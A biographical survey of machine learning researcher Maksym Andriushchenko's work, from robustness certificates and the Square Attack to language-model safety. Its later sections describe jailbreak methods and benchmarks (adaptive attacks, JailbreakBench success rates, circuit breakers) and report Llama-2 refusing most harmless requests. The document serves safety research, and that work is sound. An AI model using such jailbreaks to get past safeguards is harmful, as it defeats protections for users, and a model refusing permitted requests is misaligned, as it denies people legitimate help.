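# Maksym Andriushchenko's career and research, from adversarial robustness to AI safety

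## Studies in Ukraine and Germany, and early proofs of robustness (2012–2019)

Maksym Andriushchenko is a machine learning researcher from Ukraine who works on AI safety. He received his PhD from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in 2024. Since September 2025 he has led the AI Safety and Alignment group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in southern Germany.

### Terms

Much of his early work concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photo of a traffic sign as a 30 km/h limit. Someone then brightens some pixels and darkens others, each by too little for the eye to notice, and the classifier labels it 70 km/h. The altered photo is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as changing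 each pixel by at most 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of photos that the classifier labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. Many papers report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. A robustness certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a given photo can change the label the classifier assigns.

Attackers who can read a model's internals usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. The attacker submits altered photos, looks at the answers and keeps the alterations that bring the model closer to a mistake. In adversarial training, the most common defence, developers generate adversarial examples while they train the model and include them, correctly labelled, in the training data. Sharpness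 measures how much the training loss (the model's error on its training data) rises when the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, change slightly.

The other terms concern large language models (LLMs), which generate text. Post-training turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. It normally includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with such a request anyway. An LLM agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. Agents also face prompt injection, an attack in which someone tries to divert the agent from its user's task by hiding instructions in material it reads.

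### From Dnipro to Saarbrücken

Andriushchenko studied software engineering at the National University of Railway Transport in Dnipro from 2012 to 2016 and graduated with honours, according to the CV in his PhD thesis, *Understanding generalization and robustness in modern deep learning* (2024). During his last eight months there, he also worked part-time as a data scientist at PrivatBank, a Ukrainian bank, on predictive modelling and personalising online shopping. In October 2016 he started a master's degree in computer science at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, with a two-year scholarship from DAAD, the German Academic Exchange Service. His adviser was Matthias Hein, a specialist in machine learning theory. Andriushchenko finished the degree in August 2019.

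Biographies differ slightly on where he took this degree, because Hein moved from Saarland to Tübingen partway through it. The CV lists only Saarland and describes Hein as "from the University of Tübingen", while the Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen* lists both universities. In May 2017 both men gave Saarland as their address. On papers from late 2018, Hein's address is Tübingen and Andriushchenko's is still Saarland. The *Prof. Matthias Hein* page of Cyber Valley, a regional research network, dates the news of Hein's appointment to an endowed chair at Tübingen to 30 November 2018. By June 2019 Andriushchenko was using a Tübingen address too. The University of Tübingen's *Prof. Dr. Matthias Hein* page lists him among Hein's former master's students.

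In his thesis, Andriushchenko thanks Hein for introducing him to the field and inspiring him to pursue a PhD, and he admires Hein's ability to produce influential work "even with limited academic resources". When he won a European dissertation prize, he told ELLIS (2025) that his PhD adviser and Hein had "helped shape my research taste".

### The 2017 bound

Their first joint paper appeared seven months into the degree. At the time, researchers mostly judged a defence by attacking it, and new attacks kept breaking defences that had survived the old ones. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived, for each input, a minimum distance it must move before the classifier's answer can change. They presented the paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

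A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. To change the output, an attacker must close the gap between the highest score and another class's score. The norm (length) of the difference between the two scores' gradients limits how fast this gap can shrink as the input changes. Dividing the gap by the largest such norm in the neighbourhood of the input gives a lower bound on how far the attacker must move the input.

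In symbols, let x be the input, c the predicted class, j a rival class, and f_c and f_j their scores. Choose a radius R, and let M_j(R) be the largest norm of ∇f_c − ∇f_j at any point within distance R of x. Then the rival j cannot overtake c under any change smaller than

min { R, [f_c(x) − f_j(x)] / M_j(R) }.

The certificate for x is the smallest of these values over all rivals. The cap at R is needed because the proof bounds the gradients only within that radius.

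If the gap is 2 and the largest gradient norm within radius 1 is 4, the quotient is 0.5. This is below the cap of 1, so no change to the input smaller than 0.5 alters the answer. Bounding the gradients only within radius 0.3 would limit the certificate to 0.3. A very large radius can also weaken the certificate, because the largest norm can grow with the radius but can't shrink. If the norm never exceeds 3.5 within radius 0.6, using that radius instead of 1 raises the certificate to about 0.57. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore searched for the best radius for each input.

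Earlier researchers had suggested bounding the gradients once over the whole input space. This is quick to compute but underestimates robustness, because a good classifier should be nearly flat over large regions and steep only near the boundaries between classes, and the steepest parts determine a global bound. In the paper's tests, the local certificates were up to eight times larger.

They also used the formula to train networks, by adding a penalty on the differences between gradients at the training points. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this improved the certificates with similar or better test error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the certificates were not clearly better. In one MNIST example, changes of size 1.2 and 1.1 were enough to make networks trained with two conventional forms of regularisation misread a "1", though the image was still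 plainly a 1. With the new penalty, the change had to reach 2.6, which left the digit somewhere between a 1 and an 8.

All these certificates were for kernel methods (an older family of classifiers) and networks with a single hidden layer. The same calculation quickly requires too much computation for deeper networks, and the paper called tight bounds for deep networks a major open problem.

### ReLU networks, far from the data and close to it

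Most deep image classifiers of the period used ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this geometry to prove that scaling up an input can make a network arbitrarily confident in its prediction. As the input is multiplied by larger numbers, it moves outwards along a ray. Since the regions are convex and finite in number, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each class's score changes linearly, so the score with the largest slope exceeds the others by a growing margin, and the network's confidence in that class tends to 100%. This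 happens in almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical slopes in the region. Rescaling the confidence afterwards does not prevent it.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, and Andriushchenko and his co-authors tested image classifiers experimentally. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5% on random noise, where an even split among the ten classes would give 10%. When they adjusted the noise to raise confidence, it reached 100%. Training the network to assign equal confidence to every class on noise lowered the average to 10% on random noise, but it was still 98.5% on adjusted noise. They then borrowed the idea behind adversarial training and trained on the worst noise they could find near each sample. This reduced confidence on adjusted noise to 11.2%, and test error did not rise (8.4% against 8.9%). The method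 was less effective on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other classes, where average confidence was still 76.4%. The paper was an oral presentation at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019.

The same regions can also yield certificates. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018; presented at AISTATS 2019) computes two distances for each input: to the edge of its region, and to the nearest point where the region's linear formula would switch to another class. If the edge is closer, its distance is a valid certificate, because the answer cannot change before the input leaves the region. If the switching point is closer, its distance is exactly the smallest change that fools the network. Ordinary training produces tiny regions, which make the certificates nearly worthless, so the paper adds a penalty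 that pushes both boundaries away from the training points. Francesco Croce, a member of Hein's group, shared first authorship with Andriushchenko and became a long-term collaborator.

The table gives their results for a small convolutional network on MNIST when every pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack column gives the robust error that attacks demonstrated, and the certificate column gives the proven upper bound on robust error.

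| Training | Ordinary test error | Robust error, by attack | Robust error, by certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.91% | 74.0% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 0.82% | 3.0% | 100% |
| Adversarial training plus the new penalty | 1.19% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Adversarial training alone may well have produced a robust network, but nobody could prove it for any image. With the penalty, the two bounds meet. The penalty also made networks much faster to check. With a standard network, a general-purpose solver spent almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images and certified about 1% of them. With networks trained with the penalty, it took 35 to 79 minutes and certified at least 99.3%.

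The photographs in CIFAR-10 were harder for the combined method. With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, its robust error was somewhere between 47.9% and 54.2%, and ordinary test error rose from 24.6% to 35.4%.

### Decision trees

Another way around the difficulty is to choose a model whose robustness is easy to prove. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) does this for boosting, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees and is popular for data in tables. The simplest tree, a stump, compares one feature with one threshold. If an attacker may shift every feature independently by up to a fixed amount, the worst case for a sum of stumps can be found separately for each feature by checking the few thresholds within reach. This gives the exact robust error in time that grows only slightly faster than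 the number of stumps.

Deeper trees combine features, which makes the exact worst case intractable to compute in general. Andriushchenko and Hein instead found the worst case for each tree separately and added these up. The sum can overstate the overall worst case, because there may be no single change that is worst for every tree, but a certificate based on it is still valid. They trained the trees to minimise this bound directly.

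On a breast cancer dataset, with features scaled from 0 to 1 and shifts of up to 0.3, robust error for stumps fell from 98.5% to 10.9%, while ordinary test error rose from 2.9% to 4.4% or 5.1%, depending on the variant. For trees, robust error fell from 81.0% to 6.6% with no loss of ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, also with changes of up to 0.3, the trees had a certified robust error of 12.5%. The best certified convolutional network had 8.1%, but several others did worse than the trees. Andriushchenko and Hein saw this as a sign of how much networks were giving up to become provably robust, since their trees decide using individual pixel values. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, the trees' robust error was still 74.7%. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2019 and won a best paper award at that year's Swiss Machine Learning Day.

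### What certificates cover, and a defence that only looked robust

A certificate holds against every attack within the threat model, including those not yet invented. Attacks give no such assurance, and Croce and colleagues could measure how much one overestimated robustness. For one traffic-sign network, they knew the smallest change that would fool it on 12,596 of 12,630 test images. The Carlini-Wagner attack, then considered state of the art, found changes at least 10% larger than necessary for 2,330 images, which made those images seem safer than they were.

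A proof of robustness covers only the changes included in its threat model. A bound on small pixel changes does not cover a rotated sign or one with a sticker on it, and Andriushchenko concedes in the thesis that bounds of this type are not a sufficient definition of robustness. A certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, not that it is correct. A model without a certificate may still be robust, as the adversarially trained network in the table illustrates. The most serious practical limit was that in 2018 the methods did not scale to ImageNet, the large photo collection on which the field tested its best classifiers. Andriushchenko notes in the thesis that practitioners tend to prefer adversarial training, which scales to large networks and gives higher robustness in tests, though without proof.

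Researchers therefore had to test large models by attacking them, and a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) had proposed training networks to give similar scores, or logits, to pairs of images. It reported that the method raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%, and that a less computationally demanding version, which needs no adversarial examples in training, was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

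In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues retrained the two variants that need less computation and attacked them harder. Against the standard attack, which takes 40 steps along the gradient from a single starting point, the networks kept an accuracy of 62.4% and 70.6% on MNIST. An attack with 200 larger steps and 10,000 random starting points per image reduced this to 4.1% and 5.0%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell only from 95.2% to 88.0% under the stronger attack.

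Plots of the error around individual images showed why. The variants that need less computation had made the error surface bumpy, so attacks that climb the gradient got stuck on small peaks, but adversarial examples still existed and an attack could find them from the right starting point. The full method, which pairs images with their adversarial versions, did better on MNIST, where it was about as robust as adversarial training. But a model that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, dropped from 31.8% to 3.6% accuracy under attack.

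Mosbach and colleagues recommended trying many attack settings and random starts before believing a claim of robustness. Even an attack that used the model's outputs instead of gradients had missed most of the vulnerability when run from a single start, leaving the two variants that needed less compute at 44.8% and 54.1% accuracy. Andriushchenko returned to gradient-free attacks at EPFL, where he and Croce developed the Square Attack.

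## Doctoral research at EPFL on robustness and generalization (2019–2024)

Andriushchenko started his PhD at EPFL in September 2019 under Nicolas Flammarion, who heads the Theory of Machine Learning laboratory. His thesis, dated 24 May 2024, has two parts of three papers each. The first part covers how to test models for robustness and how to train robust models with little compute. The second covers generalization, meaning how well a model performs on data outside its training set. Andriushchenko credits Flammarion with helping him move from robustness to generalization and then to large language models. The examiners were Sébastien Bubeck, Florent Krzakala and Zico Kolter, whose robustness papers the thesis draws on. Rachid Guerraoui chaired the jury.

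### The Square Attack

The work on logit pairing had shown how a defence can mislead attacks that follow the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2019) introduced an attack that does not use gradients. Andriushchenko and Croce were joint first authors, with Flammarion and Hein as co-authors, and the paper appeared at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2020.

The attacker sees the score that the classifier gives each class, and nothing else. The method is random search, an optimisation technique from 1963:

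1. Cover the photo with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each colour channel, shift each stripe up or down, at random, by the maximum the threat model allows.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, shift all its pixels up by the maximum, or all of them down, again at random.
3. Submit the result to the classifier and subtract the highest wrong class's score from the correct class's score. If this margin has shrunk, keep the square. Otherwise undo it.
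4. Repeat, with smaller squares over time, until the classifier gets the photo wrong or the queries run out.

With a budget of 10,000 queries, each of the first squares covers 5% of the photo. That share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On a photo 224 pixels wide, the squares shrink from 50 pixels wide to 3.

Squares work well because convolutional networks scan an image with small square filters. The paper proves that, for a given number of changed pixels, a roughly square patch fully contains the filter at the largest number of positions. In a test on the network ResNet-50, squares with one sign per colour took 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign.

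The table compares the attack with two earlier black-box attacks, Bandits and SignHunter, on 1,000 ImageNet photos. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the average number of queries in successful attacks, with the failure rate in brackets.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
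| SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

On VGG-16, the attack needed a median of one query, so the opening stripes were usually enough. Its advantage was smaller when the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel. Under this limit, it failed on 7.1% of photos for Inception v3, while Bandits failed on 9.8%.

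Flat areas or small bumps in the error surface can stall an attack that follows the gradient. The Square Attack doesn't need an informative gradient because it only compares scores before and after a fairly large change.

Mosbach and colleagues had needed up to two million gradient steps per image to break the two logit-pairing networks for MNIST. A single run of the Square Attack, with at most 20,000 queries, did about as well and left accuracies of 6.1% and 2.6%. Gradient attacks were still stronger in some cases. On one CIFAR-10 network, a gradient attack with 100 restarts left 1.7% accuracy and the Square Attack left 7.2%. The two kinds of attack therefore work best together, and Croce and Hein combined them in AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning. Andriushchenko later reused random search against language models.

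### RobustBench

By 2020 researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, but it was often unclear which defences worked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests every model the same way. Croce and Andriushchenko shared first authorship with Vikash Sehwag of Princeton and Edoardo Debenedetti, a master's student whose project Andriushchenko supervised.

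RobustBench sets the data and the threat model. On CIFAR-10, for example, an attacker may change every pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, and on ImageNet by up to 4. Other leaderboards cover changes of limited Euclidean length and common image corruptions.

It also restricts which models can enter. A classifier must have usable gradients, process the same photo the same way every time, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and no standard test measures them reliably. Entrants must also have a public paper and share their trained model.

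The leaderboard ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which runs three gradient-based attacks and then tries the Square Attack on the photos the model still classifies correctly. If the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than another 0.2 percentage points, the software warns that the result may be unreliable. The idea for this warning came from a defence whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and 30 runs of the Square Attack lowered this to 7.4%. If an outside attack finds a lower accuracy than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows that figure too.

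The first analysis, of more than 80 downloadable models, found that several published defences were much less robust than reported. The best entries still used adversarial training, improved by extra data, early stopping or averaging the parameters over training. All the highly robust CIFAR-10 models lost some accuracy on unaltered images. Most were also underconfident. Their confidence differed from their actual accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for a standard model. Robust models did not always leak more about their training data, although earlier work had suggested they would.

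These rankings are based on attacks, whereas Andriushchenko's early certificates were proofs of robustness. A successful attack proves that a model can be fooled on a given photo, but a failed attack does not prove the model robust on that photo, because a better attack might succeed. The leaderboard's figures are therefore upper bounds on robust accuracy. Certificates give lower bounds, but Croce and colleagues left them out because they often fall far below the true value. Croce and colleagues also warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

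In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still described RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. It criticised the leaderboard for including only robust models, which prevents readers from seeing how much ordinary accuracy these models lose. The loss has shrunk over the years but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

### Catastrophic overfitting and GradAlign

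Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because it requires new adversarial examples throughout training. The usual method takes about ten gradient steps per example. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one step, which shifts every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in the direction that should raise the loss according to the gradient.

Wong and colleagues had reported in 2020 that FGSM training can suddenly fail, which they called catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked this failure on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have seen a large improvement.

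One step finds the worst change only if the loss is close to linear around the photo, so that the gradient points the same way throughout the neighbourhood. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with the cosine between the gradient at a photo and the gradient at a randomly shifted copy, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. During the collapse, the cosine dropped from 0.95 to 0.05.

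They found the same failure in a tiny network with a single layer of four filters, where they could look for the cause. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small noise. When they set it to zero, the cosine recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the problem to particular filters.

Wong and colleagues had proposed starting FGSM from a random point because they thought this made the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it mainly made the perturbations smaller. Reducing the step size from 8/255 to 7/255 without a random start gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with the random start. When perturbations of up to 10/255 were allowed, training with the random start also collapsed.

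Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

Ω = E[1 − cos(∇ₓℓ(x, y; θ), ∇ₓℓ(x + η, y; θ))].

Here x is a photo, y is its label, θ is the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss, and η is random noise of up to ε per pixel. E is the average over photos and noise. The penalty is zero when the gradients point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

With GradAlign, FGSM training did not collapse at any allowance tested, up to 32 out of 255, and it narrowed the gap to ten-step training with the same ordinary accuracy. Its main drawback was that it made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. It was also not always needed to prevent collapse, since plain FGSM training on ImageNet was stable at the usual allowances of 2 and 4.

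Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later simplified the remedy in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*. They first aligned the model's output scores instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and worked better. They then found that adding noise to the photos was enough without any alignment.

### How far larger models help

The top of the RobustBench leaderboard filled up with very large models from industrial labs, which raised the question of whether more computing power would eventually solve the problem. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, with Andriushchenko among the co-authors. They varied model size, training method, number of attack steps and data, and fitted the best results to the formula

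robust accuracy = C × (compute)^0.01.

With an exponent this small, ten times the computation raises accuracy by only about 2.3%, for instance from 60% to 61.4%, and increases the electricity bill about ninefold. Adding a million synthetic images improved accuracy considerably more.

The study used only one set of small images, and its best model reached 60.14%. When the team followed a published recipe with a reported result of 63.58%, they got 59.92%. They took this as a sign that such recipes are fragile, but it also means the fitted curve may be lower than what the best training could achieve.

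In 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reported 73.71% after training on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. It also found that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A model with 79 million parameters beat it by about one percentage point, using less than a third of the computation. More computation therefore helps if developers use it for good data and a suitable model size, which fits the 2023 finding that increasing model size alone helps little.

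*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) called it unresolved whether scale helps the robustness of language models more than it hurts. Another option is to use more computation while a model answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this can improve robustness considerably if training has prepared the model to use the extra computation, though its tests were mostly on smaller models that process images and text.

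### Sharpness and generalization

Sharpness applies the idea of robustness to a model's parameters instead of its inputs. A popular intuition is that flat solutions generalize better because a model in a wide, flat region of the loss surface should still have a low loss when new data shifts that surface slightly.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues published in 2021, turns this into a training method. At each step it finds the small change to the parameters that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. It aims to minimise

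max L(w + δ) over all changes δ of length at most ρ,

where w are the parameters and L is the training loss. Adversarial training has the same form, with the change applied to the photo.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) often improves test accuracy. In a 2022 paper that became a thesis chapter, Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that the usual explanations for this improvement, including convergence to flat solutions, were incomplete. Another chapter studies ordinary training with large steps, which make the parameters bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss. Andriushchenko and his co-authors found that this bouncing pushes the model towards using fewer features.

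In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues then tested the intuition itself. Plain sharpness has a known flaw, which is that multiplying one layer's parameters and dividing the next layer's by the same number can change the sharpness without changing the model's answers. They therefore used adaptive sharpness, which measures each change to a parameter relative to that parameter's size.

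The table gives the thesis's rank correlations between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error. A value of 1 means both measures rank the models identically, and −1 means the rankings are reversed. If flatter models generalized better, the values would be clearly positive.

| Models | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | −0.42 |
| CLIP, an image model pre-trained on far more data, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | 0.20 |
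| BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 50 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | −0.36 |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | −0.68 |

The correlations depend on how sharpness is defined. Rescaling the models' outputs to a common size changed the ResNet figure to 0.30 and the first ImageNet figure to 0.08. One average-case definition gave 0.46 on those ImageNet models, but −0.11 on similar models pre-trained on a larger dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photos, flatter CLIP models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.58.

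Sharpness correlated more closely with the learning rate, the size of the training steps. On CIFAR-10, models trained with higher learning rates were flatter, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.63. High learning rates often help when a network is trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning they can destroy useful features from pre-training. Flatter models can therefore generalize better in one setting and worse in another.

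Sharpness appears in theoretical upper bounds on test error, but a valid bound may be too loose to tell which of two real models is better, so only experiments could check whether sharpness can. Because experiments on a few hundred models cannot rule out every possible definition of sharpness, Andriushchenko and colleagues also analyzed a very simple network. They showed that its average-case sharpness equals the sum of the sizes of its effective weights, while its worst-case sharpness equals the largest of those sizes. The sum is a good guide to test error when only a few inputs matter, and the maximum is when many do. The right measure therefore depends on the data, so no single definition can work everywhere. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness did still predict test error well.

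### Collaborators, funding and prizes

Francesco Croce, who had worked with Andriushchenko on ReLU networks in Hein's group, co-wrote papers with him throughout the PhD. They worked together on the Square Attack and RobustBench, and then on Sparse-RS, which was presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2022 and extended random search to attacks that change only a few pixels or a small patch. The sharpness study followed in 2023. In early 2024 they published *Long Is More for Alignment* with Flammarion and Andriushchenko's master's student Hao Zhao. It proposes a simple way to select examples for teaching language models to follow instructions. In the thesis, Andriushchenko thanks Croce for "an inspiring example of how to get things done".

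The CV lists one internship during the PhD, a remote position at Adobe Research under John Collomosse from July to October 2021. It led to *ARIA*, a paper for a 2022 workshop on media forensics. The paper studies how to make image attribution, which traces a picture back to its source, robust to adversarial changes. The work was part of the Content Authenticity Initiative, which aims to counter disinformation and fake content online.

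An EPFL fellowship of $60,000 paid for Andriushchenko's first year. Google awarded him a PhD fellowship of $80,000 a year from 2022 to 2025, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy added $10,000 a year for travel and equipment from 2022 to 2024.

The thesis won the Patrick Denantes Memorial Prize, which EPFL (2025) describes as the award for the best thesis in its computer science department. In December 2025 it also won one of that year's two main ELLIS PhD Awards. ELLIS cited the work on efficient adversarial training, black-box attacks and RobustBench, and the evidence that popular sharpness measures mostly reflect training settings. It also credited Andriushchenko with identifying catastrophic overfitting, although in his own paper he credits Wong and colleagues with that and claims only the explanation and the remedy. Flammarion told EPFL that this project and that of another of his students,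 who had won a Google fellowship, both "take a rigorous theoretical approach while still delivering concrete outcomes".

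## The move to language models and tests of their safeguards (2023–2025)

Andriushchenko began working on the safety of language models in autumn 2023, during the last year of his PhD. In a September 2025 talk, *AI Safety and Alignment Group*, he described this as his work over the previous two years. He had studied language models before, but not their safety. For example, a 2021 paper with Marius Mosbach and Dietrich Klakow examined why fine-tuning BERT is unstable.

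Andriushchenko red-teamed OpenAI's fine-tuning service as an external expert in October 2023, according to the CV in his thesis. Red-teamers attack a system with its owner's consent to find its failures, and this service lets customers continue training OpenAI's models on their own data. In December 2023 he published a single-author paper on attacking GPT-4, which reused the search idea behind the Square Attack. The paper won a Swiss AI Safety Prize in 2024. He explains his concern in the thesis introduction, writing that more data and larger models had not made AI robust by themselves, and that carefully chosen text could still manipulate models trained on trillions of words.

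*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) showed that adapting known search methods was enough to make the leading safety-trained models of the time comply with harmful requests. Another paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, found that models trained to refuse a request can still comply when it is reworded in a simple way.

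*Long Is More for Alignment*, from the same period, was his first work on post-training data. Its method was to select long examples, which could be competitive with more elaborate methods.

After his PhD, Andriushchenko stayed at EPFL as a postdoctoral researcher until he moved to Tübingen. According to the Tübingen AI Center, he had by then worked on AI safety with OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the security company Gray Swan AI.

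### JailbreakBench

Tests of a chatbot's safeguards are harder to standardise than tests of an image classifier, because someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful instead of just checking whether a label is wrong. Research groups used different judges, measured the resources an attack used in different ways and often kept their prompts secret, which made their results hard to compare.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) introduced a common test with a public leaderboard modelled on RobustBench. Andriushchenko was one of four joint first authors. The test contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. The team wrote 55 and took the rest from earlier collections. Each request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which helps show whether a model refuses everything that sounds suspicious. For example, one harmful request asks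 for a business model for a fake charity, and its counterpart asks about businesses that have illegally used donations.

To choose a judge, three experts labelled 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, and the team added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. A judge that looks for fixed phrases agreed with these labels only 56% of the time and counted 64.2% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. GPT-4 agreed 90.3% of the time and Llama-3-70B 90.7%. The team chose Llama-3-70B because its parameters are public, so other researchers can repeat the test with the same judge. Llama-3-70B missed 5.5% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless cases.

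The table gives the share of the 100 harmful requests for which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Popular handwritten jailbreak | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

Anyone who tested Llama-2 with only the first three attacks would have thought it almost perfectly safe. As with image classifiers, failed attacks do not prove a model safe. In his 2025 talk, Andriushchenko listed as an open question what a meaningful guarantee for a language model would look like.

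Llama-2 also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna. Some of these requests are borderline, but the difference suggests that Llama-2's caution made it considerably less useful to ordinary users.

The team also tested three defences in detail. The best, Erase-and-Check, reduced the success rate of the strongest attack to between 8% and 25%, depending on the model. These figures probably overstate how well the defences work, because the team reused prompts that had worked on the undefended models without adapting them. The benchmark also covers only text and does not let attackers change the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

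A high score for an attack does not measure real-world harm either. Chao and colleagues note that most of the information they request from the models is available through search engines.

### Circuit Breakers

If an attack gets past a model's refusal training, little stops the model from completing a harmful answer, and adversarial training often fails against new attacks. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed acting on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Andriushchenko worked on the paper at Gray Swan AI, and his co-authors included Zico Kolter, an examiner of his thesis.

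The idea is that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write harmful text, whatever the prompt. If training makes those states useless for writing such text, developers need examples of harmful output but do not need to foresee every attack.

The method starts with two copies of a model. One stays fixed, and training changes the other. Both read texts from two collections:

1. For harmful texts, training pushes the changed model's representations away from the original ones until the two are at right angles. The original states no longer guide the output, and the model should break off into nonsense or a refusal.
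2. For ordinary conversations, training keeps the changed model's representations close to the original ones, so that the model remains useful.

In symbols, the training loss is

c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c₂ · ‖k − k′‖.

Here h and h′ are the original and changed representations of a harmful text, and k and k′ are those of an ordinary text. The maximum with zero stops the first term from pushing h and h′ more than a right angle apart. At the start of training, c₂ is zero, so only the first term counts. The weights then shift gradually until both terms count equally.

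If a model already refuses well, a harmful request would trigger a refusal before the model reached the harmful states, so the team often removed the request and trained on the harmful answer alone. For Llama-3, they also added refusals to the second collection to preserve the model's ability to refuse.

Across nine kinds of attack and a condition without an attack, circuit breakers reduced the average rate of compliance with harmful requests from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, and from 38.1% to 3.8% for a Llama-3 model with 8 billion. An adversarially trained Mistral model complied with 31.7%. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation skills scored out of ten, circuit breakers lowered Mistral's score by less than 0.1 points, while adversarial training lowered it by 1.6. However, the Llama model's refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ordinary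 users, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

The team also gave a Llama-3 agent 100 requests for harmful actions, such as fraud or harassment. Circuit breakers reduced its compliance by more than 80%, even when the team forced the agent to begin with a tool call.

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations and to content a model should never produce. Protection also depended on the training examples. A model trained on one category of harm was best protected against that category, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime gave less protection against other categories than training on a broad one.

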